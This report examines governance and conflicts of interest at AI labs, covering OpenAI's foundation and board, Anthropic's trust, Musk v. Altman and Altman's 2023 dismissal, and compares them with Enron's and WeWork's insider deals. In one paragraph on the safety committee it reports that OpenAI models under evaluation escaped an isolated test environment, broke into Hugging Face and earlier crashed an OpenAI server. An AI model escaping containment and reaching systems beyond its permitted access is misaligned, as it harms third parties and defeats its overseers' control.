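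The Foundation owns only about 26 per cent of OpenAI by value, but its Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The IRS could therefore argue that the Foundation has more than half of the votes. OpenAI could reply that choosing directors is only one of the things shareholders vote on. The IRS would probably have the better argument, since choosing the board matters more than almost any other vote. But the structure is unusual, and it is hard to be confident how a court would treat it.

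A stricter law applies to private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company. With few exceptions, they may not buy from or sell to their insiders at any price, so nobody has to prove that a deal was unfair. The OpenAI Foundation appears to be a public charity. Converting it to a private foundation would cause other problems, because a private foundation and its insiders together usually can't own more than 20 per cent of a business.

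A deal at a fair price involves no excess benefit, even if it makes a later pause in training unaffordable.

### State charity law

California has a demanding self-dealing law for charities incorporated there. If a director has a material financial interest in a deal with the charity, the other directors must know about the interest, find that the deal is fair, and conclude after investigating that the charity could not have got a better one with reasonable effort. Alternatively, the charity can ask the state's attorney general or a court to approve the deal.

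California also limits "interested" directors to 49 per cent of a charity's board. These are people the charity has paid in the past year for work other than serving on the board, and their relatives. A director who owned a third of a supplier but had never worked for the charity would not count as interested.

Probably neither rule binds the OpenAI Foundation, which is incorporated in Delaware. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI describes the Foundation directors' duties of loyalty and care as duties under Delaware law. Delaware has no comparable self-dealing code for charities and mostly applies its general company law to them. Even if California's rule bound the Foundation, it would be hard to apply to a contract between OpenAI's business and Helion, because it covers deals to which the charity itself is a party.

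Both attorneys general can still take action. California supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there, and the Foundation does both. The Foundation's directors could also sue over a breach of duty, but members of the public generally can't. Bracy writes that California's attorney general, responding to a public records request, confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI. That does not mean the state has found any wrongdoing.

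### What OpenAI promised in October 2025

OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It changed the plan after the two attorneys general intervened, and they agreed not to object to the new version in return for commitments from OpenAI. The table lists the commitments that matter most for conflicts of interest and safety. The last column draws partly on a compliance review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring.

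| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission | The rule is in the charter, but OpenAI has not explained what counts as a safety or security decision |
| Stopping a release | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model even if it meets OpenAI's own risk limits | The committee has formally requested two delays |
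| Separate directors | The committee's chair and at least one other director sit only on the Foundation's board | Zico Kolter is chair; Paul Christiano joined the board in September 2026 |
| Independent directors | They form a majority of the company's board, which decides who qualifies | Altman is the only manager on the board |
| Conflicts of interest | OpenAI has "robust" policies, and only independent directors sit on its audit, pay and nominating committees | OpenAI has not published its policy or confirmed who sits on these committees |
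| Notice | California gets 21 days' warning before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | No such change is known |

Of these rules, only the one on safety decisions directly addresses how private interests might affect the testing or release of a model. It forbids directors from considering shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest", which would include a director's stake in a chip supplier. A board that rushed out a model to help Cerebras raise money would break OpenAI's charter even if the release was profitable.

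Such a breach would be hard to prove because the rule concerns directors' reasons, and directors could honestly misjudge their own. The rule also applies to the board, while managers make many of the decisions about testing. Brockman, for example, has nearly $30 billion of OpenAI shares but is not on the board. OpenAI could also treat a huge computing contract as an ordinary business decision, in which directors may consider profit, even though the contract would make a later pause more expensive.

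The promises on conflicts of interest are much vaguer. They don't ban outside holdings or require OpenAI to publish them. OpenAI must notify California before a change of control, but not before buying $10 billion of chips from a director's company.

Directors who meet the definition of independence may also have conflicts of interest. Two directors who joined in 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are OpenAI customers, and Not For Private Gain argues that a majority of the directors have business ties that could affect their judgement. Still, being a customer is a weaker reason to rush a release than owning shares, because a customer may want a new model sooner but also suffers if it is unsafe.

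There is also a dispute over what the charity received for giving up part of its claim on the business. Bracy says no independent appraiser confirmed that its 26 per cent stake was a fair exchange. Delaware hired an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse the restructuring, but the state's announcement includes no valuation. When California agreed not to object, it relied on information from OpenAI, including a statement that the terms were financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. California could reopen the question if that information proves wrong.

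Not For Private Gain's first assessment, *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

### Has the Foundation used its power?

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

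Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* is some evidence against that. He said the safety committee had formally requested model delays twice, had caused others by asking for more information before its final review, and had met no pushback from anyone at the company. He also testified that, in his experience, OpenAI had not put profit before safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But he was a defence witness, and the public doesn't know how long the delays were or what they cost. The committee's record would also look similar if it asked for delays only when managers already expected them.

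The Foundation's oversight faced a harder test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Earlier that month, the models had crashed one of OpenAI's own servers. The company repaired it and resumed the tests within three days. The committee has authority over both how OpenAI develops models and how it releases them, but it is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier problems.

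Not For Private Gain thinks the incident may show that OpenAI is failing to put its mission first in safety decisions. Poor engineering judgement would also explain it, and the campaign's evidence doesn't connect the incident to anyone's investments. Its complaint about resources is stronger. It found no sign that the Foundation has staff to help the committee's part-time directors supervise a company with thousands of employees.

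If the company defied the committee, the Foundation could remove the company's directors. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be voting on whether to dismiss themselves. The exceptions, Kolter and Christiano, can attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers. Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, also advises the US government on AI standards and will recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

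The Foundation also has a large financial interest of its own. Its stake in OpenAI is worth about $200 billion, so a release that raised the company's value by 1 per cent would add $2 billion to its charitable funds. Directors who wanted to spend that money on curing diseases could sincerely believe that an early release served the mission. The Foundation could avoid this conflict by selling its ordinary shares, since its Class N shares would still let it choose the company's board. But it would give up any later growth in the value of the shares it sold.

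### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, in a case that might have clarified how charity law applies to OpenAI's leaders. But on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

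KTVU reported that the time limits for suing were two to three years, and Musk sued in 2024. OpenAI's lawyers argued that any charitable trust had ended in September 2020, when Musk stopped giving money, and that his gifts had no conditions. Musk's lawyers pointed to Brockman's journal, in which Brockman wrote that he could gain as much as $1 billion if OpenAI became a business.

The jurors never decided how to interpret that journal or whether there was self-dealing. The verdict form shows that they answered only the questions about the time limits and did not rule on the accusations, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Even a ruling on those accusations might have revealed little about Helion or Reddit, because Musk's claims were about turning a charity into a business, not about whether OpenAI paid a fair price in any particular contract.

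Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, because the precedent would be "incredibly destructive to charitable giving", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. There were no reports of an appeal ruling by early December 2026.

The verdict in Musk's case doesn't prevent the attorneys general from bringing their own cases, since they were not parties to his. California generally gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, much longer than Musk had.

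### What directors of a public benefit corporation owe the public

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose. Anthropic's public purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The law doesn't say how much weight to give each factor, so a director could defend either delaying a model for six months to protect the public or releasing it now to benefit the stockholders.

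A court will accept the balance the directors struck if they were informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it. Owning the company's shares doesn't by itself make a director interested for this purpose. A director with $1 billion of Anthropic shares could therefore vote for an early release and still get this protection.

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so a patient harmed by one of OpenAI's models could not use this law. At a private company, the stockholders who sue must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares, which is about $17 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. Brockman owns about 3.5 per cent, so he could sue alone. At a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough if that is less than 2 per cent. About 24,100 Anthropic shares would have met that minimum at the offering price of $83.

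Suing Anthropic is therefore much easier, but winning would still be difficult. Disinterested directors who get the balance wrong usually don't have to pay damages, so lawyers have little financial reason to take such a case. Stockholders have rarely tried to use this power, and they are an odd group to rely on, because many would profit from the decisions such a lawsuit would challenge.

Under OpenAI's charter, directors may consider only the mission when they decide a safety question, while Anthropic's charter lets directors weigh safety against profit. SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta are ordinary companies, so their directors don't have even the weaker duty that Anthropic's directors have.

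### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic relies more on who chooses its directors. It intends the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust to be financially disinterested and to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees hold Class T shares, which receive no profits but let them elect at least four of the board's seven members. They can also remove the directors they elect.

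The trust gains nothing when Anthropic's share price rises, so it avoids the OpenAI Foundation's $200 billion conflict of interest. But directors and managers, not trustees, decide when to release a model, and Anthropic's description of the trust includes no rule against trust-elected directors owning Anthropic shares.

Through their company's single Class F share, the founders have 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors other than the trust's. They can't use the share to choose the trust's directors, so they alone could not stop the trustees from electing a board willing to delay a model.

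Anthropic's founders might be able to overrule its trust with help from other stockholders. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said a large enough majority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Since the listing, employees have also held Class E shares, which vote only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz concluded that founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and he expects it to control Anthropic only after enough founders leave. He also thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

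The trustees may have no financial interest in Anthropic, but many of the people who can overrule them have a large one. An employee whose savings are mostly in Anthropic shares would lose money if the trust imposed a long pause. But some employees joined because they were worried about AI, and they could refuse to help the founders override a delay they thought was necessary.

If Anthropic's chief executive wanted to release a model that the trustees considered unsafe, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to stop the release, or replace enough of them that the new board would stop it. The model could be released before they succeeded. OpenAI's safety committee could order a halt immediately, but it is closer to the business than Anthropic's trustees are, because its members answer to a board made up mostly of the company's own directors.

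Neither arrangement deals fully with outside holdings. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee can't sit on the company's board, but the October 2025 conditions don't require committee members to sell shares in suppliers. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem, depending on how strictly the company defines "financially disinterested". A trustee with no Anthropic shares but a large holding in a chipmaker would still lose money if Anthropic stopped buying chips.

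## How has OpenAI's board handled its leaders' conflicts?

OpenAI's directors knew that Altman had a stake in Helion before they dismissed him in November 2023, but some of them felt they knew too little about his other investments. The next board strengthened the company's conflict-of-interest policy and assigned an audit committee to review leaders' conflicts. The board has kept the details private, so the best evidence of how the new system works comes from a few deals that became public for other reasons.

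### What the directors knew in 2023

Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, testified that the board knew about Altman's and Brockman's interests in Helion when it considered an energy deal with the company. She said neither man voted on the deal, Local News Matters (2026) reported. It still gave her a bad feeling, because it was unlike anything else the board had considered. She objected to the bet on fusion rather than the conflict, which she already knew about.

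Directors who stayed on after Zilis left wanted to know more. Tasha McCauley, a director since 2018, testified that Altman was not forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. Directors also worried that he had not disclosed potential conflicts of interest, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

Zilis's account doesn't contradict these complaints. If an executive discloses a stake only when a deal comes up for a vote, the directors can judge that deal, but they won't learn about stakes in companies whose deals never reach them. They also can't tell whether the executive keeps steering the lab towards industries he has invested in. A full list of Altman's stakes in hundreds of start-ups would have been long and mostly irrelevant, but it would have let the directors decide for themselves which ones mattered.

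The Startup Fund is a clearer example of the board lacking information. Helen Toner, who joined the board in late 2021, said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had not told the directors he owned the fund, even though he presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Altman said in court that he held the fund temporarily and earned nothing from it. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer Toner's complaint, because directors can't check whether an arrangement is harmless if they don't know about it.

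### Why the board dismissed Altman

Undisclosed interests were probably a minor reason for Altman's dismissal. Toner testified that the process began when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, raised serious concerns about Altman. She blamed a "pattern of behavior" rather than a single act, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). Her reasons included his lack of honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight.

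Sutskever had discussed his concerns with the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, and at least one of them asked him to collect screenshots as evidence. On the first page of the document he prepared, he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" and said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

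Some of the complaints were about safety decisions. Toner learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. OpenAI and Microsoft had created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review risky models before release. Toner testified that Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval. OpenAI then released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without a safety board review, and Altman told the directors that the model didn't need one.

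Microsoft both supplied and invested in OpenAI, so it could gain from an early release through its stake in the company and through its own products. Its release of GPT-4 is therefore the closest thing in the testimony to a safety decision that a financial interest might have changed. But accounts of Toner's deposition don't explain why Microsoft skipped the review, and a misunderstanding between two large companies is also plausible. The accounts also don't connect either release to Altman's outside holdings.

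David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said a board could not accept a chief executive's release of a model without a safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe. He based this on facts that Musk's side still had to prove. John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified for OpenAI, called Schizer's evidence repeatedly wrong, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). But the criticisms Wang describes mainly concern Schizer's view that the nonprofit had made bad deals.

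Altman denies that he lied to the board and blames misunderstandings. He testified that the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain further, so he could not correct any gaps in his disclosures. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the dynamics behind the dismissal remain contested three years later.

### How the decision fell apart

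The board dismissed Altman on a Friday and reinstated him by the following Tuesday. Employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone else who wanted to leave. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She had complained about Altman's management, but she wanted him back and thought the directors had not followed a process that people could trust.

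Financial interests may have made it harder for the board to stand by its dismissal of Altman, because many of the people who could destroy the company by leaving also had a stake in its value. Sutskever, who helped remove Altman and then supported his return, estimated in 2026 that his stake was worth about $7 billion. He said he regretted the dismissal, but the trial coverage doesn't link his change of mind to his shares. Microsoft's offer also made the employees' threat to leave more credible, though its chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied demanding that Altman return.

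The Mendocino Voice reported that Altman agreed to come back only if the old board left and OpenAI appointed a new one that was "stable" and "would work with me". Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats and D'Angelo kept his, according to The Letter Two's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Resumes Board Role Amid New Appointments, Probe Conclusion* (2024). The board still has the legal power to dismiss Altman, but any director who considers using it knows that the last attempt ended with his return and three directors' departure.

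### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. Over three months its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, when Altman rejoined the board.

WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors led to his dismissal. It concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticised them for acting hastily, without giving important people advance notice, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns.

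The firm also said that the directors had not dismissed Altman because they were worried about unsafe or insecure products, how fast OpenAI was developing AI, the state of its finances, or what it had told its investors, customers and business partners. Altman's supporters can fairly cite this against the theory that the board removed him because it had discovered a dangerous model. But the summary doesn't rule out Toner and McCauley's sworn complaint that Altman misled the board itself. WilmerHale even found that the directors had accurately described their reasons when they said publicly that he had not been consistently candid.

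The summary does not mention Altman's investments, either as a cause of the dismissal or as one WilmerHale had ruled out. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the lawyers examined his holdings, checked what he had told the directors about them, or asked about the Startup Fund.

OpenAI did not release the investigation report, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Companies often keep lawyers' findings private to avoid weakening their position in later lawsuits, and Musk had sued OpenAI days earlier. Zilis testified that her main concern about the aftermath of the dismissal was that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

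The new board also had a reason to want a favourable result, since it was created by the deal that brought Altman back. Still, the firm said that the old board had described its own reasons accurately, which it probably would not have done if it simply wanted to please its client. Bret Taylor, who chairs the new board, told reporters that the review had found the former directors acted in good faith.

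### The new policy and the audit committee

Along with the summary, OpenAI announced that it was strengthening its conflict-of-interest policy, adopting new governance guidelines, opening an anonymous whistleblower hotline and creating more board committees. It named only one of these committees, which was to deal with mission and strategy.

The public learned of the audit committee mainly through the *Wall Street Journal*, which reported that the board had created it to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman. The *Journal* also reported that OpenAI had never released the details, so the public doesn't know whether Altman must give the committee a full list of his holdings, whether the committee can block a deal or only advise on it, or when he must step aside.

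OpenAI announced its stronger conflict-of-interest policy in March 2024 and its partnership with Reddit in May. Altman still had a large stake in Reddit and took part in the negotiations. He testified that the board had agreed to this. Unless the talks were nearly finished by March, the new policy either allowed a chief executive to negotiate with a company he partly owned or let the board make an exception.

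The policy evidently doesn't ban deals with companies linked to Altman either, because OpenAI has since made agreements with Helion, Cerebras and Merge Labs. Business Today reported that boards of public companies typically restrict their top executives' outside investments. OpenAI would have struggled to apply such a rule to Altman in 2024, since he already owned most of these stakes. It could have required him to sell some, but a forced sale of private company shares might have been slow and expensive.

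In March 2024 the board also added a former head of the Gates Foundation, a former general counsel of Sony and the chief executive of Instacart, a grocery delivery company. People with that experience should be well qualified to examine contracts. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for more powerful AI, testified that she was concerned the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Fidji Simo, the director from Instacart, became an OpenAI executive in 2025. No evidence suggests that the prospect of a job influenced her as a director, but a board that wants to check its managers should be careful about hiring its own directors.

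### Directors with businesses of their own

OpenAI's directors have had conflicts too, and the board has dealt with them in different ways.

| Director | Other interest | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | AI work at Tesla | Left the board in 2018 |
| Shivon Zilis | Children with Musk | Disclosed in July 2022; the board let her stay, and she left in 2023 |
| Reid Hoffman | Investments in AI start-ups | Left in March 2023 |
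| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe app offers several companies' chatbots | Kept his seat after the dismissal |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service | Became chair after the dismissal |
| David Vélez and Robin Vince | Run the banks Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI customers | Joined in July 2026 |

Musk and Hoffman ended their conflicts by leaving the board. Musk told staff that Tesla would probably recruit engineers who might otherwise work for OpenAI, according to Joshua Achiam, now the company's chief futurist. Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, wanted to avoid conflicts between OpenAI and the AI companies he invested in. OpenAI lost two of its best-known supporters this way, which shows a real drawback of requiring every director with a conflict to resign.

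In Zilis's case, the board relied on trust. She told Altman and Brockman that Musk was the father of her twins only after a news outlet told her it was about to report this. The directors considered whether she should stay and decided she could. Altman testified that the decision was "a close call for me personally" and that he valued her advice. Zilis said she did not discuss her board work with Musk. But in 2018, before she was a director, she had asked him whether to stay close to OpenAI's founders "to keep information flowing", and he had said yes. The directors might have decided differently if they had known about that exchange.

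Taylor's conflict is harder to resolve because it could arise often. Sierra's agents run on language models, so he might care what OpenAI charges for its models and whether it sells agents that compete with Sierra's. D'Angelo has a similar interest, since Poe competes with ChatGPT for users and depends on models from labs such as OpenAI. Each could leave the room when the board discussed a contract with his own company. Recusing them from general decisions about OpenAI's prices or products would be more difficult, because such decisions are a large part of a director's work.

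*OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that Vélez and Vince joined as OpenAI was considering a stock market listing in 2027. OpenAI is probably a small part of either bank's business, so the two CEOs' conflicts look milder than Taylor's. The policy is private, so outsiders can't check when any of the four must step aside.

### The letters of May 2026

In a letter to Altman dated 8 May 2026, the House Oversight Committee asked for all documents since 2015 about the audit committee and OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies. It also requested a briefing from OpenAI's chief legal officer, general counsel or another officer responsible for the audit committee, and set a deadline of 22 May. The House committee did not ask Altman to testify, although The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*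 reported that it did.

The requests were sensible because the documents would fill most of the gaps in public knowledge. The letter's account of events is less reliable. It says the directors asked Altman to step down because they had not known about his investments, but Toner and McCauley gave broader reasons under oath. Its main example of charitable money increasing a start-up's valuation is the Helion proposal, which OpenAI turned down.

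On 12 May ten Republican state attorneys general wrote to the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, saying that Altman's conduct "raises serious legal questions and demands close scrutiny", according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). They wanted the SEC to examine OpenAI's registration documents carefully and make sure that conflicts of interest and executives' transactions were disclosed publicly.

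The attorneys general argued that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of OpenAI, since many hold funds that would have to include its shares after a listing. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) notes that SOC Investment Group had made a similar request about SpaceX's filings nearly a week earlier. The argument is strong because a pension fund that tracks an index can't avoid a company whose governance it distrusts. But SEC staff review such filings anyway, and Item 404 would still let OpenAI leave out some of Altman's smaller stakes.

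OpenAI did not immediately respond to Bloomberg Law, and the SEC declined to comment. No reply to the House committee was public by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether the briefing took place. OpenAI's draft registration document also remained confidential, leaving the attorneys general no public filing to examine.

### Did the system work on Helion?

OpenAI's refusal to invest in Helion is the best evidence that someone there can say no to Altman. Without OpenAI's money, Helion cut its fundraising target from $1 billion to $250 million and the valuation it was seeking from $35 billion to about $15 billion, Business Today reported. That reduced the likely value of Altman's stake by around $6 billion. Taylor testified that Altman had been "transparent" and had recused himself from discussions about Helion.

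Taylor's evidence deserves some weight because some shareholders had privately suggested him as Altman's successor, so he might have gained from criticising Altman. But he was also defending a process he was responsible for as chair, and "recusal" at OpenAI has not always ruled out taking part in negotiations, as Altman did with Reddit.

The refusal is weaker evidence about the audit committee, because OpenAI has not explained who made the decision or why. The committee may have rejected the proposal because of Altman's conflict, or managers may have thought that $35 billion was too much for a company that was running out of cash. According to Zilis, the old board knew about the Helion stakes and kept Altman and Brockman out of the vote, so those precautions predated the 2024 reforms.

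Critics point out that OpenAI keeps its policy secret and that some employees avoided the internal channel about Helion. The employees' reluctance is weak evidence against the policy, because they were worried about a lawsuit. Secrecy doesn't prove that the policy is bad, but it means outsiders have to trust OpenAI's claims about it. That is awkward because the board's last open dispute with Altman was about whether it could trust him.

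The evidence suggests that OpenAI can stop a large and obviously overpriced deal. The board let Altman take part in the Reddit negotiations, which are a better test of how OpenAI handles less obvious cases.

### Does the safety committee have a role?

OpenAI's audit committee examines leaders' financial interests. Its Safety and Security Committee reviews models and can stop their release, but OpenAI has not announced any role for it in reviewing conflicts of interest.

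This division could leave a gap if a leader owned part of a less secure company set to host a new model. The audit committee could approve the contract because the price was fair, and the safety committee could approve the model because it passed its tests, without either committee asking why OpenAI had chosen that host.

The safety committee already asks for more information before its final reviews, so it could presumably ask who has invested in a supplier. Its chair, Zico Kolter, might also hear about a conflict when he observes the company's board meetings, unless the audit committee has already handled it privately.

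## What happened when other boards approved insiders' deals?

Outsiders can't see how OpenAI's audit committee works, but they can see how Enron's worked because investigators obtained its papers after the energy company collapsed in 2001. Enron's directors knew about their finance chief's conflict of interest and ordered many safeguards, most of which did very little. The board of WeWork, an office rental company, approved deals with its chief executive that became embarrassing once they were public. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, barely had a working board.

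These cases are famous because they went badly, so they can't show how often insider deals go wrong. They are more useful for showing how particular safeguards fail.

### Enron and the LJM partnerships

In 1999 Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, proposed to set up investment partnerships that would do business with Enron. He would control and partly own them. Enron's code of conduct barred employees from profiting from a company that did business with Enron, unless the chief executive found that the arrangement would not harm Enron. Kenneth Lay, the chief executive, agreed to set the rule aside and asked the board to ratify his decision.

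The idea made some commercial sense. Enron wanted to sell assets quickly, and Fastow's partnerships could decide faster than an outside buyer because he already knew the assets. According to Altman, OpenAI's directors had a similar reason for letting him negotiate with Reddit, since he knew the most about the dispute.

An accountant at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, saw "conflicts galore" and asked a colleague why any sane director would approve the arrangement. But the board approved the first partnership, LJM1, in a one-hour telephone meeting that also covered a share split, a new corporate jet and a Middle Eastern power plant, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). It approved LJM2 that October. One director threw away the document inviting people to invest in LJM2 without reading it. The document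 named two of Fastow's subordinates as partners, though neither had permission to take part.

Enron's board also commissioned its own investigation, which Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) published as *Report of Investigation*. Winokur had chaired the committee that recommended LJM2, so only Powers and Troubh judged the board's conduct. Baird and Picker (2002) reprint that chapter in *Enron*. The investigators' lawyers came from a forerunner of WilmerHale, the firm that later investigated Altman's dismissal. Enron's full report became public, whereas OpenAI has released only a summary of WilmerHale's findings.

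The table compares the main safeguards with what the two investigations found.

| Safeguard on paper | What happened |
|---|---|
| The chief accounting officer and chief risk officer approve every deal | One mainly checked that other people had signed, the other looked mainly at risk, and some deals reached neither |
| Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's president, also approves every deal | His signature is missing from many forms, and he denied having to approve the deals |
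| Nobody who reports to Fastow negotiates for Enron | His subordinates did so in at least 13 deals |
| A form confirms that each deal is on the terms strangers would accept | The form came with boxes already ticked, and some deals closed before anyone completed it |
| The audit committee reviews the deals every year | It held two reviews, each lasting between 10 and 30 minutes |
| The finance committee reviews them every quarter | It held one such review |
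| The compensation committee checks what Fastow earns from the partnerships | It obtained no figures until newspapers wrote about the partnerships |

The directors had expertise, and the audit committee's chair was a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school. But at its first annual review, the committee worked from a single sheet that listed eight deals and described each in ten words or fewer. Its members never asked for the approval forms, which were only a few pages long.

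A check on Fastow's earnings might have exposed the problem early. In May 2000 he told the finance committee that he spent about three hours a week on the partnerships and that LJM2 expected an annual return of about 18 per cent. In October he gave LJM2's investors a figure of 51 per cent. That month the finance committee asked for a review of his pay. Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the compensation committee, asked a manager about the outside income of all Enron's top officers. He didn't name Fastow because he didn't want to start gossip. She didn't provide the information, and he let the matter drop.

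A year later, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the partnerships, LeMaistre and another director called Fastow, who admitted he had made $45 million. LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes. The board put Fastow on leave the next day.

Skilling reasoned that Fastow would put Enron first, because Fastow had shown him a handwritten note indicating that his stake in Enron was worth much more than his stake in the partnerships. Powers and Troubh rejected this reasoning in the chapter that Baird and Picker reprint. If an executive owns 0.1 per cent of a company, worth $50 million, and 10 per cent of a supplier, worth $5 million, and the company overpays the supplier by $10 million, the executive gains $1 million through the supplier and loses only $10,000 through the company. The executive's incentive depends on the percentage owned on each side, as with Altman and Helion.

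Fastow and his colleagues made a lot of money from Enron. His family foundation turned $25,000 into $4.5 million in about two months. But the accounting did Enron far more damage. Enron used the partnerships to set up what looked like insurance against falls in the value of its investments. The insurer's main asset was Enron's own shares, so when the shares and the investments fell together, it couldn't pay. Powers and colleagues estimated that these arrangements inflated Enron's earnings by almost $1 billion in little more than a year. In October 2001 Enron announced a $544 million charge and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. Powers and colleagues wrote that the accounting announcements destroyed investors' trust, but they did not study the other causes of the bankruptcy.

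Most of the safeguards tested whether Enron got a fair price. Powers and Troubh concluded that the price was often irrelevant, because it wasn't clear that Enron had really sold anything. An AI lab's audit committee could make a similar mistake if it compared prices for computing power but never asked whether the contract would make it too expensive to pause training.

Enron's directors said that managers had misled them and that Andersen had approved the accounts every year. Both claims are partly true. In February 2001 Andersen's partners privately discussed suggesting a special committee to examine whether the deals were fair. Two of them met Enron's audit committee a week later, but there is no evidence that they mentioned the idea. But the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the directors knew enough to demand answers. It recommended that listed companies ban deals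 with businesses that their senior staff own or run. Powers and Troubh thought that the board should have refused at the start to allow a conflict that needed so many controls. Most of the directors interviewed by Senate staff still said they would support a similar arrangement elsewhere, with proper controls.

Enron differs greatly from the AI labs. Fastow's partnerships existed almost entirely to trade with Enron, whereas Helion, Cerebras and Reddit have other customers and investors. Enron used LJM to hide losses, whereas SpaceX recorded its Valor deals openly as debt. Enron's directors could recall only two dissenting votes in many years, while OpenAI turned down Altman's proposal to invest in Helion.

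Enron's rules were stricter than OpenAI's practice in one respect, though. On paper, they barred even Fastow's subordinates from negotiating on Enron's behalf with his partnerships, while OpenAI let Altman himself take part in the talks with Reddit. Enron's rule would be harder to apply to a chief executive, because nearly everyone at the company reports to that person, so directors or outside advisers would have to negotiate instead.

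### WeWork and its landlord

WeWork leased buildings for years at a time and rented out desks in them. Adam Neumann, its co-founder and chief executive, owned part of some of those buildings. In January 2019 the company told Fortune (2019) that its audit committee reviewed such deals, its board approved them, and investors knew about them and had not objected. It did not explain how the review worked. Neumann held more than 65 per cent of the votes, so he could probably replace the directors responsible for checking his deals.

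The public learned the details on 14 August 2019, when WeWork filed its S-1. In the first half of that year, it had paid $4.2 million to landlords linked to Neumann, and it owed them about $237 million in future rent, according to the CFA Institute (2019). The Real Deal (2019) reported that WeWork had lent him $362.1 million in April at 2.89 per cent interest. The company had also paid $5.9 million for the trademark "we" after deciding to rename itself The We Company, and Business Insider pointed out that Neumann controlled both the buyer and the seller.

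Another WeWork director, Steven Langman, also had a conflict of interest, because he had co-founded an investment firm that ran property funds jointly with the company. WeWork's future payments on leases connected with those funds came to $728.4 million, about three times what it owed landlords connected with Neumann.

WeWork's written policy required insiders to report their deals, and either a majority of the board or the whole audit committee had to approve them. Audit committee members with a personal interest had to stay out of the discussion, but the published policy did not apply that rule when the full board considered a deal.

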